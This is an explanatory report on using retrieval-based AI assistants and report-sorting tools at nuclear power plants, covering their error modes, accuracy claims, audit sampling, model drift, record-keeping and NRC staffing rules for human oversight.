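Before a user asks a question, the software splits every document into passages of perhaps a few hundred words, because a language model handles a few relevant passages better than a whole archive. Paper records first go through optical character recognition, which turns a scanned page into text. *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that PG&E planned to combine character recognition with retrieval at Diablo Canyon. Character recognition may misread a smudged "4.5" as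 "45", and a split in the wrong place can separate a vibration limit from the heading that names the pump.

The software then builds an index, using an embedding model to convert each passage into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so a search for "vibrate" can find a report that mentions only "rough running". Nuclear records are full of abbreviations, which a general model may misread. Atomic Canyon therefore trained its own embedding models, called FERMI, on more than 53 million pages of NRC documents, according to World Nuclear News.

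When the engineer asks her question, the software converts it into numbers too and compares it with every passage. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

Here q is the list for the question and p is the list for the passage. Real lists have hundreds of numbers, but in a two-number example, q = (0.8, 0.6) and p = (0.6, 0.8) both have length 1, so their similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A score near 1 means the question and passage are about much the same thing, but the passage may still be wrong or out of date. The scores for the pump might look like this.

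| Passage | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| Condition report, 2021: pump 2B vibrates after start, coupling worn | 0.91 |
| Maintenance procedure, revision 6: vibration limit 7 mm per second | 0.88 |
| Maintenance procedure, revision 7: vibration limit 4.5 mm per second | 0.87 |
| Condition report, 2014: pump 2B running rough, mussels in the suction strainer | 0.79 |

The software sends the top three passages to the language model, along with the question and an instruction to answer only from those passages. The model generates three statements: a worn coupling caused the vibration in 2021, replacing it fixed the problem, and vibration must stay below 7 millimetres per second. It adds a link to a passage after each statement. The engineer should open each link and compare the statement with the record.

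This method has an advantage for preserving knowledge. The language model does not need to have learned the plant's records during training, so when the plant revises a procedure, staff only have to replace the document and index it again. The engineer can also read her predecessors' original text.

### Four ways the answer can be wrong

The limit of 7 millimetres per second is out of date, because revision 7 lowered it to 4.5. The two revisions have nearly the same wording, so the software scores them nearly the same. The revision number may be on a cover page that the software stored as a separate passage. In *Working smarter in nuclear*, the founders of Nuclearn told Appleyard that their users can see which revision the software drew on. That helps if the display also shows that a newer revision exists.

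Deleting old revisions would prevent this error but lose history. If the pump ran at 6 millimetres per second in 2015, an engineer needs revision 6 to know that this was acceptable at the time. It is safer to keep both revisions and mark the older one as superseded. An article in NS Energy also recommends strict version control and a full history of changes, but it promotes a document management product that provides them.

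The answer also omits the blocked strainer of 2014, because that report ranked fourth in the search results and the model received only three passages. The incident would also be missing if nobody had scanned the report. Nuclear Engineering International reports that nuclear sites keep decades of logs, maintenance records and drawings, many of them in scanned files or closed repositories. Checking the citations will not reveal a missing record, because none of them points to it. If the software independently finds each relevant record 90 per cent of the time and a full answer needs three, it will find all three in about 73 per cent of cases (0.9³).

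Nuclearn's co-founder Jerrold Vincent told Nuclear Engineering International that users say the software makes them "feel more confident that I haven't missed something". The pump engineer might feel the same confidence even though she had missed something.

Two other errors are easier to catch, provided someone checks the cited report. The software might retrieve a report on pump 1B, which is the same model but belongs to the plant's other unit. It might also cite a passage that doesn't support its claim. For example, the 2021 report might record that mechanics replaced the coupling, but not that the vibration stopped. If the software says the replacement stopped the vibration, a hurried reader may accept the claim because the report is real and covers the right pump.

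| Error | In the pump example | Would opening the cited record reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Superseded procedure | The answer gives the limit from revision 6 | Only if the record is marked as superseded |
| Missing record | The answer omits the blocked strainer | No |
| Wrong passage | The answer describes pump 1B | Yes, from the equipment number |
| Unsupported citation | "Replacing it fixed the problem" | Yes, if the engineer reads the whole passage |

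This method does not suit questions that require counting across many records. The NS Energy article suggests that staff could ask a language model for the three most common design faults at several plants over two decades. To answer, a system would have to classify thousands of records and count the faults of each type. A system that fetches only a handful of passages cannot do this, but its answer could sound just as authoritative as one based on a full count.

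Errors can also enter the archive. If the engineer copies "replacing the coupling fixed the problem" into a new condition report, the software will index her report with the others. An engineer who asks about the pump in 2035 may then find two records that seem to confirm each other, although one came from the other.

### NIVA and the industry's shared records

NIVA, short for Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, applies this method to documents that the whole industry shares. Axios reports that Atomic Canyon built it after winning a competitive solicitation. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026) describes the other organizations' roles. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an industry body that collects reports of events at plants, sponsored the project, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) managed it. Both contributed technical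 work, as did the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), a trade association, and the plant operator Constellation. Four more operators sat on the oversight committee.

NIVA has two working parts. The Knowledge Assistant uses NRC guides and reports, NEI guidance, INPO standards and EPRI technical reports to answer questions. The Operating Experience Assistant finds accounts of past events and lets users ask follow-up questions about them. This assistant could be especially useful to a small plant. A fault that occurs once in 50 years of reactor operation would occur about twice a year across 94 US reactors, but staff at a plant with one reactor might never have seen it.

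The pump engineer could use NIVA to find couplings that wore out at other plants, but she would find her own plant's blocked strainer only if the plant had reported it to the industry. Atomic Canyon sells a separate platform, Neutron, for searching a station's own procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. As the company describes them, neither NIVA assistant reads sensors or operates equipment. The organisations that supply the documents keep control of their data, according to Austin.

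These limits may soon matter less. Atomic Canyon plans to pilot a troubleshooting assistant later in 2026. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the assistant would suggest possible points of failure and guide staff through technical questions step by step, with citations. That would make NIVA a form of decision support, with the same risk of automation bias.

NIVA's developers do not appear to have published accuracy figures for it. Atomic Canyon's announcement describes a six-month pilot but gives no error rate, and Austin's March slides label every screenshot as unverified output. Nuclear Engineering International writes that field tests at Diablo Canyon proved the AI could handle nuclear jargon without dangerous errors, but it gives no results. Atomic Canyon and Idaho National Laboratory have announced plans for a public benchmark of retrieval-augmented generation in nuclear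 work, which could supply the missing figures.

For now, tests of language models give a rough idea of how well an assistant might perform. EPRI (2026) found that leading models answered about 83 to 86 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly. Accuracy fell by about 27 percentage points when the models had no answers to choose from. On expert-level questions, the top models scored only 46 to 71 per cent. The lower figures are more relevant because plant engineers ask open questions.

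Those scores are not NIVA's, and good documents could raise them. In EPRI's tests, searching the web added only about 2 to 4 per cent and sometimes brought in misleading material, which should be less common in a collection chosen by the industry. Handbook passages helped the unmodified Gemma model much more in the reactor operator examination, so the gain seems to depend heavily on the model and the documents.

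### The IAEA and Euratom archives

The IAEA has similar plans for its own archives. It has run a repository of nuclear literature, the International Nuclear Information System, since 1970. In December 2025 it signed an agreement with Atomic Canyon to make its unclassified information, including its publications, easier to search with AI. The company may also use IAEA data to refine its models, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agreement sets out aims, and neither side has reported how well the search works.

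Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, asks for a system that covers more than 20 years of European nuclear research in its 2026 call for proposals, the European Commission's *Scaling AI-Driven Knowledge Management and Knowledge Preservation*. The system must always show the source of an answer and include checks that answers are reliable and not misleading. The call allows six months for a pilot, six for full implementation and four years of operation.

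The Commission also wants the software to recognise important terms, connect them to standard concepts and organise the material in a structured map. A plant could use the same idea to find its missing strainer report. If the index linked each record to an equipment number, the software could list every record about pump 2B, whatever words the writer had used. But the Euratom system will hold research reports, manuals and papers, not a plant's condition reports.

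### Sorting condition reports

Nuclearn's CAP AI sorts new condition reports into categories as they arrive and sends each one to the people who should deal with it. A plant can produce 10,000 to 20,000 reports a year, according to Jensen Hughes' *Using Machine Learning to Mitigate Risk in Nuclear Power Plants*. They cover problems ranging from broken office chairs to leaks and broken pipes.

The best-known figures for the tool come from an investor. SJF Ventures' *Why We Invested in Nuclearn* states that in one case CAP AI and a related maintenance tool automated 87 per cent of more than 38,000 condition reports and saved over 5,600 hours of engineering time. That implies about ten minutes a report:

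(5,600 × 60) / (0.87 × 38,000) ≈ 10 minutes

Ten minutes per report is believable. Nuclearn's own *Backlogs are risk* assumes that manual screening takes 15 minutes per report, that a plant has 40 reports a day and that half of them are screened automatically. On those assumptions, a plant would save about 1,800 hours a year, or roughly one full-time job. But the 5,600 hours may also come from multiplying the number of reports by an assumed time, and SJF Ventures does not say whether the figure allows for the time staff spend checking the software's work.

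The investor also claims "99.95% accuracy in regulatory-critical decision support" without defining accuracy. If it means that the software sorted 99.95 per cent of the 33,000 automated reports correctly, about 17 were wrong. How serious that is depends on how many of the 17 described important problems. If one report in 100 described an important problem, the software could have missed up to 5 per cent of about 330 such reports. It could have missed half if only one in 1,000 did, since there would be just 33. In that second case, a program that marked every report as unimportant would be 99.9 per cent accurate but miss every important problem.

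SJF Ventures gives no separate error rate for important reports and does not say what happened to those the software sorted wrongly. A department that receives a report about another department's valve will probably send it back, but a report wrongly classed as minor may never get a second reader, so the plant might learn of the mistake only when the equipment fails.

A plant could check the claim by having staff re-read a random sample of the reports. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 2,000 was wrong, they would need to read about 6,000 and find no errors. At ten minutes each, this would take 1,000 hours, less than a fifth of the time SJF Ventures says the software saved.

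People also make mistakes when sorting reports. Reuters Events' *AI gains ground in nuclear industry* notes that manual sorting is subjective and error-prone, even though experienced staff spend tens of hours on it, and that the process costs the industry hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Idaho National Laboratory developed its own sorting tool, MIRACLE, partly for this reason. Without an error rate for the human screeners, nobody can tell whether the software makes the process safer or only cheaper. Having staff and software sort the same old reports, with known outcomes, would allow a fair comparison.

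The consultancy ScottMadden looks beyond speeding up the plant's screening committee and asks whether every condition report still needs to go to it.

### Is the paperwork part of the safety work?

Developers say their software lets newcomers draw on other people's experience. When Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI in July, its chief executive, Brad Fox, described the product as "putting decades of plant experience in front of the engineer". It combines sensor readings with work history, operator logs, condition reports and procedures. Several plants already use it, and Nuclearn reports faster diagnosis there but gives no figures.

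A good search tool is often better than relying on colleagues' memories. Without one, a new engineer who can't find the 2014 report has to hope that a colleague remembers it. With one, she can read it herself, whoever is at work that day. But she gets only the text, while the people who opened the strainer also know how the pump sounded and what they suspected first.

In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report for the AI Now Institute, Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf (2025) object to the idea that documents are merely an obstacle to getting work done. In nuclear licensing, an operator has to demonstrate to the regulator that it controls the plant's risks. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the purpose of this process is to reason about the plant's safety, explore trade-offs between designs and communicate why the plant is safe. If a language model writes the documents, the operator may have the text without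 understanding the safety reasoning behind it.

A US Department of Energy experiment is a good test of this argument. FedScoop's *Energy Department speeds up nuclear regulatory process with AI* reports that a team used AI to convert a safety analysis into a 208-page licence application in one day, a job that normally takes a team four to six weeks. The safety analysis already existed, so if those weeks usually go into reformatting, little understanding is lost. But if engineers normally find gaps in the analysis while they write the application, the AI has removed a check.

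The NRC's Nicholas Buggs told a symposium that experts always validate the outputs when the agency uses AI. Such checks should catch many factual errors. They are a weaker reply to Guerra and Khlaaf, because a reviewer sees the argument the software produced but not the alternatives a writer would have considered and rejected.

Their report concerns licensing, but Guerra's broader point in AI Now Institute's *Power companies are using AI to build nuclear power plants* applies to operating plants. She says nuclear energy is safe partly because people "spend a lot of time learning from the things that go wrong". Plant staff do this through condition reports and operating experience.

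The argument is weak for much of the sorting, because categorising a report of a broken chair teaches nobody about the reactor. It is stronger for small technical faults, because a person who reads all the reports may notice a connection between them. A damp cabinet, a sticking relay and a failed fan each look minor, but if all three are in the same room, there may be a leak above it. If people read only the 13 per cent of reports that the software does not handle, and these three are no more likely than others to be among them, the chance that anyone sees at least two of the three is about 5 per cent (3 × 0.13² × 0.87 + 0.13³).

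People can miss such a pattern too. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse in Ohio found that boric acid from leaking coolant had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining in one place. For years, staff had been cleaning boric acid off the air coolers and replacing radiation monitor filters clogged with rust-coloured deposits. They had records of these problems and had spent time on them, but did not make the connection. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC itself had all failed to follow up relevant operating experience adequately.

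Software could help here, since it can compare a new report with every earlier one, while a person may remember only the last few weeks of reports. It could have made the connection at Davis-Besse only if someone had designed it to look for links between different systems, because a tool that sorts each report separately would not find them.

Guerra and Khlaaf's argument is most convincing for cause evaluations, in which an engineer works out why something failed. This is close to what they describe in licensing, because the engineer has to propose causes, look for evidence against them and decide what else might be affected. If the software drafts an evaluation that blames the coupling, the engineer may check every citation without asking about the strainer.

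Writing procedures raises the same concern. Fox told Appleyard that one team had halved its preparation time for procedures with Nuclearn's assistant. Some of the time saved had surely gone to formatting and searching. But an engineer who has to write out a ten-minute wait between operating two valves may stop to ask what the wait is for, and loses that prompt when a program copies it from the previous revision.

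Searching operating experience falls somewhere between these cases. The old way of searching forced engineers to read many irrelevant reports, and some may have learned from them by accident. Losing that accidental learning seems acceptable if it helps an engineer find the right report, as long as she still reads it and works out whether the other plant's pump is comparable to hers.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI assistants can preserve a plant's knowledge and pass it on. The closest is an Anthropic trial in which software engineers learned less when they had an AI assistant. A plant could run a similar test in which half of a group of engineers write a cause evaluation themselves and the other half start from an AI draft. A week later, all of them would predict what would happen if a related part failed.

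### What the archive does not contain

A mechanic may know that pump 2B always sounds rough for the first few minutes on a cold morning. If he never wrote this down, no retrieval method can find it. The assistant will still return the passages closest to the question, because some passage always has the highest score. Designers can set a minimum score below which the assistant reports that it found nothing useful, but if they set it too high, the assistant will also withhold good records that use unusual words.

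Even with a complete archive, the engineer would have to decide which record matters. The 2014 report may be more relevant to her problem, even though the 2021 report matches her question more closely. An experienced mechanic would check the suction pressure to distinguish a blocked strainer, which lowers it, from a worn coupling, which does not. Somebody could add that rule to the archive, but the next case would need another, and recognising which rule applies often takes experience.

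The newcomer also has to know what to ask a search assistant. If she asks only about couplings, it will mostly return reports about couplings, whereas a colleague walking past the pump might tell her to look at the strainer before she has thought of a question.

A plant can use the assistant's failures to find gaps in its records. If staff flag every question the assistant couldn't answer usefully, managers will have a list of questions to ask the mechanic before he retires, through the interviews and demonstrations that plants already use for tacit knowledge. They can archive his answers with his name and the date, so that the assistant can pass on his advice about cold mornings.

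## What should an organisation keep when it introduces an AI tool?

A plant that lets AI sort its condition reports should keep records of how its experts used to sort them and what the tool does with each one, and enough people who can still do the sorting themselves. Otherwise the plant may not notice when the tool gets worse, and may be unable to cope if the vendor withdraws it.

The IAEA's 2025 publication on AI gives guidance on testing, records and audits in its chapters on the AI life cycle and on data. This guidance represents expert opinion, not a consensus of member states. It also has gaps and, for example, does not cover what a plant should do if its vendor withdraws a model. This section draws on existing nuclear practice to fill some of these gaps and on inference for the rest.

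*Scalable Methods to Automate Manual Work Management Activities Using Artificial Intelligence* (Al Rashdan, Giraud and colleagues, 2024) uses several utilities' records to estimate, conservatively, that a plant with one reactor has 6,000 condition reports a year. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *CAP Intelligent Advisor*, US plants must promptly identify and correct "conditions adverse to quality", so the main decision is whether a report describes one. Staff also look for significant conditions adverse to quality, a rare and more serious class.

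### Before the tool arrives

Suppose a report reads "Oil under pump 2B, about a cupful." One expert calls it a housekeeping matter, but another calls it adverse to quality because a mechanic topped up the oil two weeks earlier, and a second loss suggests a failing seal. The plant should record both answers, the final decision, what would have changed that decision and the reason for it. An archive that contains only the final category would not show a newcomer, or a model trained on it, that the earlier top-up mattered.

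Without such a record, the plant also has no reliable standard for judging the tool. Al Rashdan and colleagues had this problem when they asked an expert to assign standard topics to more than 150 reports. The results suggested that the expert had struggled to pick all the right topics, so the researchers could not measure how much their new method improved on the old one.

Old reports can help reveal disputes. Al Rashdan and colleagues developed a measure of how often similar reports have the same label, which can help staff find inconsistent decisions. In data from five utilities, a simple sorting model's accuracy ranged from about 72 to 89 per cent and tended to be higher where the labels were more consistent. But the measure cannot show which of two conflicting labels is right, so experts still have to discuss the cases.

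The plant also needs new cases that people judge without AI. The IAEA describes parallel deployment, in which a tool runs alongside the existing process, which remains the official one. During this period, two experts could independently sort 600 consecutive reports, about five weeks' worth, without seeing the tool's answers, since these could influence their own.

The organisation should not share these 600 cases with the vendor. The IAEA recommends test data that are completely independent of the data used to develop a model, because a model can score well on the cases used to develop it and still do badly on new ones. Storing the experts' reasons and disagreements alongside the test cases goes beyond the IAEA's guidance, but these records would also make good training material for new staff.

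### What to record for each report

Once the tool is in use, the plant should be able to reconstruct any decision. The record for the oil leak might look like this.

| What to keep | Example | What the plant can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, prompt and settings | Version 4.2, prompt 7 | Whether a change to the tool caused an error |
| Source documents | Screening procedure, revision 12 | Whether the tool used outdated criteria |
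| Input | "Oil under pump 2B, about a cupful" | Whether the tool lacked information |
| Output | Minor, confidence 94% | What the reviewer saw |
| Human decision | Changed to adverse to quality | Whether the human check worked |
| Reason for overriding | Oil topped up two weeks earlier | What the tool failed to consider |

Suppose instead that nobody corrects the label and the pump's bearing fails a year later. If investigators find that the tool never received the maintenance history, the plant can connect it to those records. If the prompt included an instruction to ignore small leaks, the plant needs to change the prompt. If the tool gave the right label and a reviewer changed it, the plant should look at the reviewer's training and workload. Running the tool again may not show which of these happened, because a language model can give different answers to the same input.

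The prompt belongs in the record because small changes to it can have large effects. Al Rashdan and colleagues asked a language model to find equipment failures in 100 operator log entries. After they reworded the prompt to stress that a failure must be unexpected, the model's F1 score rose from 70.5 to 76.3 per cent. (The F1 score combines the share of real failures that a model finds with the share of its alarms that are right.)

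A prompt can also change the plant's criteria. *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers revised a prompt after the model wrongly marked many reports as safety events. Among other changes, they told it not to count events with a very low potential for harm. If a plant made the same change in its written screening procedure, someone would have to review and approve it.

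Plants already control such changes through configuration management, which keeps design requirements, equipment and documents in agreement. Engineers who replace a valve with a different model, for example, must assess the change and update the drawings. The IAEA refers developers of AI applications to its configuration management guidance for maintenance and version control. Treating a prompt like a controlled procedure is an inference from this practice, but an obvious one if the prompt defines what counts as a minor defect.

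The IAEA also recommends keeping a record of all data that affect a model's decisions, particularly those that concern safety or compliance. Plants should be able to trace the data from source to use and give each processing step a version number. The IAEA suggests that plants may need to store raw sensor data indefinitely to explain later failures. By the same reasoning, a plant should keep the sorting record at least as long as the condition report. The records would need little storage, since 6,000 records of 20 kilobytes each take up 120 megabytes a year.

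### How a tool gets worse unnoticed

Model drift is a gradual loss of accuracy after a model enters use. Health Imaging's *Addressing 'model drift' to recover AI performance* describes a hospital whose tool for finding follow-up recommendations in radiology reports became less accurate over time. Researchers distinguish data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answer for the same input changes. At a nuclear plant, new staff might write "seepage" where their predecessors wrote "leak", which would be data drift. A new procedure that treats every oil leak as adverse to quality would cause concept drift.

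The IAEA warns that a model may need updating as staff turn over and writing styles change, and gives condition reports as an example. Al Rashdan and colleagues found a related problem at one utility, where their simple model was 85.9 per cent accurate on reports from one period and 81.9 per cent on reports from another. The labels on the second set of reports were also less consistent. This suggests that the staff's decisions had changed, so old labels may be a poor standard for new reports.

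The number of human corrections is an unreliable warning of drift. Suppose the tool gets 1 per cent of the 6,000 reports wrong, or 60 a year, and reviewers correct half of them. If its error rate rises to 3 per cent, it will make 180 errors a year. But if the reviewers have grown used to the tool and now correct only one error in six, they will still make 30 corrections a year, while uncorrected errors will have risen from 30 to 150.

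To detect drift in its reports, the plant needs experts to judge recent ones without seeing the tool's labels. Retesting the tool on the original 600 cases will not reveal this drift, because a frozen model that gives repeatable answers will get the same score on them however much the plant's reports change. A lower score would indicate that someone had changed the model, the prompt or the software around it.

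### How many reports should people re-read?

If 1 per cent of the sorted reports are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 300 contains at least one error is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

or about 95 per cent. The plant can use the same formula for other sample sizes and error rates.

| Reports in the sample | Chance of at least one error if 1% are wrong | Chance if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
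| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

These chances hold only if the auditors recognise every error. If they see the tool's label and overlook half the errors as a result, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 falls from 95 to about 78 per cent. Auditors should therefore sort the reports without seeing the tool's labels before anyone compares the two sets of answers.

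Finding one error also does not show that the tool has become worse, since a tool with a steady error rate of 1 per cent would produce an average of three errors in a sample of 300. The plant could decide in advance to investigate if auditors find seven or more. This threshold would trigger an investigation in about 3 per cent of audits if the error rate were still 1 per cent, and in about 80 per cent if it had risen to 3 per cent.

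A random sample is almost useless for checking whether the tool misses the most serious reports. In the data from five utilities, only 112 of about 839,000 reports described a significant condition adverse to quality. A random sample of 300 would have about a 4 per cent chance of containing at least one of them.

The plant should therefore test the tool on past serious cases, and it will probably also need cases from other plants. One utility in the study had only six. Even if a tool caught all six, its true miss rate could be as high as 39 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If it caught all 112 pooled cases, the upper limit would be below 3 per cent. Al Rashdan and colleagues caution that pooling works only if the utilities apply the same criteria.

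Their best method identified 34 of the 112 serious reports and wrongly flagged only 36 others. They had set it to find about 30 per cent of the serious reports so that they could compare methods. A plant would choose a more cautious setting, which would catch more serious reports but also raise more false alarms. Until a tool does much better on this test, people should read every report about safety equipment, whatever label the tool gives it.

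The IAEA recommends periodic tests and audits but does not prescribe these sample sizes or thresholds.

### When the vendor changes the model

Companies that host language models regularly retire old versions, and a plant that rents one may have little say in when this happens. The IAEA distinguishes static models, which developers freeze before use, from dynamic models, which continue to change. Dynamic models are harder to qualify for nuclear use, because a static model needs qualification mainly at the start and again when someone installs a new version. If a vendor can update a hosted model without the plant's agreement, the plant has many of the problems of a dynamic model, even if the vendor describes each version as frozen.

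The plant can use the 600 reserved cases to test a new version before accepting it. Staff should look at every label that changed as well as the overall score. Two versions might each get 18 of the 600 reports wrong, but the old one might have labelled broken chairs urgent while the new one labels oil leaks minor.

A plant should also negotiate protections before it signs the contract. It could ask for six months' notice if the tool is to be withdrawn, the right to refuse an update until the plant has tested it, and a full copy of its records in a format that other software can read. About 3,000 new reports would arrive in six months, enough to try out a replacement alongside the old tool. These terms are an inference from the need for version control.

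A plant may not be able to obtain some of the recommended records. For example, the IAEA suggests documenting the training data and parameters of models that guide maintenance based on equipment condition, but vendors of commercial language models often refuse to disclose either. The plant would then depend even more on its own test cases, since it could not inspect how the model had changed.

### AI-written text in the archive

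AI can also help write condition reports. Al Rashdan and colleagues envisage software that suggests text as soon as an employee starts to type. An operator might enter "pump sounds like gravel" and accept the suggestion "abnormal pump noise detected". The suggestion is tidier but omits the gravel sound, which could indicate cavitation (vapour bubbles forming and collapsing inside the pump). If the archive keeps only the suggested text, neither an engineer nor a later model can recover that detail.

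Al Rashdan and colleagues had a language model elaborate on short operator log entries before another model sorted them. The F1 score rose from 87.3 to 89.3 per cent for shutdowns but fell from 73.6 to 68.3 per cent for equipment failures. With only 100 test entries, chance could explain these differences, but the results give no reason to assume that longer text contains more useful information.

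Labels can cause a similar problem. If the tool mislabels 60 reports and reviewers correct 30, the other 30 enter the archive with incorrect labels that people appear to have approved. A later model trained on the archive will learn from these incorrect labels. The IAEA warns that models that train themselves can reinforce their own patterns in a loop, and advises plants to involve people in the process.

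The plant should keep the employee's original words in each condition report and mark any text that AI wrote or changed. For each label, it should also record whether a person chose it unaided, approved the tool's suggestion or never looked at it. Whoever trains the next model can then give most weight to the unaided decisions. The IAEA recommends documenting how developers produced any artificial data and advises against relying on such data alone for tests. This advice concerns data generated to train models, so extending it to AI-assisted condition reports is an inference.

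### People who can still do the work

The IAEA recommends training users to return to manual work when an AI system degrades. Handling condition reports manually requires a written method, access to the records without the tool, and people with enough time. Assuming ten minutes per report, one person would need less than three hours to read the roughly 16 that arrive each day.

A backlog would take much longer to clear. Suppose the tool fails and about 230 reports pile up while the plant spends two weeks trying to repair it. One person reading for four hours a day can handle 24 reports a day, about eight more than arrive, and would need a month to catch up. Two people could do it in about a week. Even during those two weeks, someone should read reports about safety equipment immediately, because they may describe urgent problems such as an oil leak on an important pump.

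The plant can test this method by switching off the tool's display for one week every quarter. Staff would sort about 460 reports a year by themselves while the tool ran in the background for later comparison. These weeks would keep them in practice and show whether the manual method still works, for instance whether anyone still has access to the old forms. They would also supply cases for the audit. However, four weeks may not represent the whole year, especially if one falls during a refuelling outage.

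New reviewers need to have sorted reports themselves, or they may not think to ask whether the oil had been topped up before. The plant could require each newcomer to sort 200 old reports unaided and discuss the disputed ones with an expert before reviewing the tool's work. The reading alone would take about 33 hours. The IAEA advises that AI does not replace subject expertise and that users should still be proficient in the subject. The 200-report exercise is only this report's suggestion.

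Existing controls on organisational change could protect this ability. Before a nuclear plant cuts posts or merges departments, it normally assesses whether enough competent people will remain to work safely. In Britain, nuclear sites keep a "nuclear baseline", a statement of the posts and skills they need. With an AI tool, however, a plant may never decide to cut anything. It may leave vacancies open as the workload falls, until the last experienced screener retires. The plant could prevent this by treating the introduction of the tool as an organisational change and setting a minimum number of people who can sort reports unaided.

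In its advice on change management, the IAEA recommends established business models, such as Kotter's eight steps, which deal mainly with how to prepare staff for a change and make it last. These models may help a plant introduce the tool successfully, but they do not cover how many people the plant would need if the tool failed. The IAEA does list loss of expertise among the risks of relying too much on AI.

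### Who should own the knowledge, and what it costs

The manager of the corrective action programme, which resolves the plant's condition reports, should own the sorting criteria, the test cases and the reasons for past decisions. The IT department can run the software and the vendor can maintain the model, but neither has to answer for a missed defect. The quality assurance department should carry out the audits, so that the tool's owner does not assess its own results. The IAEA calls for clear ownership of data and suggests that either a quality assurance group or the department responsible for the automated process could provide human oversight. Dividing the work between the two is this report's inference.

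The table gives a rough estimate of the yearly cost for the example plant. The hours are assumptions, not measurements.

| Measure | Assumption | Hours a year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | Two samples of 300, ten minutes a report | 100 | IAEA recommends audits; size inferred |
| Weeks without the tool | 460 reports, ten minutes each | 77 | IAEA recommends fallback training; schedule inferred |
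| Reasons for overriding | 300 corrections, one minute each | 5 | Inferred |
| Tests of new versions | Two a year, ten hours each | 20 | IAEA recommends validation; hours inferred |
| Owner's time | Two hours a week | 104 | IAEA recommends clear ownership; hours inferred |

This adds up to 306 hours a year, or about a sixth of a full-time job. At the $200 an hour that Al Rashdan and colleagues use for staff time, it would cost about $61,000 a year. Preparing the test cases would add about $32,000 in the first year. A second opinion on 600 reports would take 100 hours, and if the experts disagreed on 60 of them, three people discussing each for 20 minutes would take another 60 hours.

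Al Rashdan and colleagues estimate that screening now costs $1.53 million per reactor a year, or about 76 minutes of staff time per report, including meetings and work by several departments. They estimate that AI could save up to $880,000 of this, a maximum that assumes AI completely replaces the human work in most steps. The yearly measures would use about 7 per cent of that saving, or about 14 per cent if the plant saved only half as much.

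Managers may be tempted to cut these hours first, because an audit that finds no problems can seem unproductive. The plant should therefore include the hours in the business case from the start, and should not buy the tool if it is worth buying only without these checks.

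## What do regulators expect of the people who work with AI?

US rules require licensed people at a reactor's controls, but none specifies how those people should check an AI system's advice. The IAEA observed in 2025 that regulatory requirements for AI in nuclear work were still at an early stage. Existing expectations come from documents with very different legal force. Plants must follow regulations, but they may depart from the guidance NRC staff use to review applications if they can justify another approach. Discussion papers show how regulators are thinking but impose no requirements.

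### Who may move the controls

At US plants operating today, 10 CFR 50.54 allows only a licensed operator or senior operator to manipulate the controls, with a few exceptions such as trainees under supervision. (A senior operator's licence also covers directing other operators.) "Controls" here means equipment that directly affects the nuclear reaction or the reactor's power, such as the control rods. A feedwater valve affects power only indirectly, so an unlicensed field operator may open it, but only with the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls.

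While its reactor is running, a single-unit plant must have at least two senior operators and two operators on every shift. During that time, a senior operator must always be in the control room, and another licensed person must always be at the controls. In 1980, the NRC began requiring a senior operator in the control room, which meant that each site needed at least two senior operators. It added a formal rule on minimum numbers in 1983 in response to Three Mile Island, according to its *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants*.

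The NRC applies the rule literally, even to absences of a few seconds. Its *Information Notice No. 95-23* describes a violation at the H. B. Robinson plant in 1994, when all the licensed operators left the area at the controls for 5 to 10 seconds while the reactor was at full power. The shift technical advisor, who had no operator's licence, noticed and told the last operator to leave that they had to go back. At Hope Creek, a supervisor left the control room without a senior operator for about 18 seconds by walking into the office next door.

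Inspectors can easily check that an operator is present, but a present operator may not be paying attention. An operator who stands at the controls and approves every AI recommendation without reading it would comply with the staffing rule.

The rule also does little to limit the software. Automatic systems have moved control rods at some plants for decades, so 50.54 cannot mean that only people may move them. Decision-support software does not operate any controls. A program could supply every diagnosis the crew acts on, and the plant would still meet 50.54 as long as licensed people were present and worked the controls.

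### Staffing under the newer rules

The NRC published Part 53, a new set of rules for advanced reactors, on 30 March 2026 (NRC, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors; Correction*, 2026). Part 53 is open to all reactor types, but today's plants operate under the older Part 50 (Power Magazine, *NRC Unveils Part 57*).

Under eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, the applicant proposes a staffing plan, which the NRC must approve. Part 53 has no table of minimum staffing numbers. If the plant needs operators to help control an accident, human factors analysis must support the proposed numbers. A plant whose design meets the criteria for coping without their help can use operators with a simpler, general licence, but it still needs enough of them to monitor the reactor continually. At both kinds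 of plant, a licensed operator must be able to shut the reactor down immediately from wherever they are working.

The applicant must also describe the roles of people and automation. eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* defines automation as a device or system that "accomplishes (partially or fully) a function or task". This definition seems broad enough to include a program that only diagnoses faults, so an applicant would have to explain who is responsible for the diagnosis.

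Two other requirements are relevant to AI advice. Operators must have an engineer available for situations that their procedures and training do not cover. A trained model is also least reliable in these situations. The plant must also directly indicate whether valves such as relief valves are open or closed. At Three Mile Island, the light on the panel showed only that the relief valve had received the signal to close. An AI estimate of the valve's position would presumably not count as direct indication either.

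Part 53 normally requires a licensed operator to monitor the plant whenever somebody uses other equipment that could affect reactor power. eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* lifts this requirement during load following, when the plant automatically changes its output to match demand. An automated control system may then be the only safeguard against an unsafe request from the grid.

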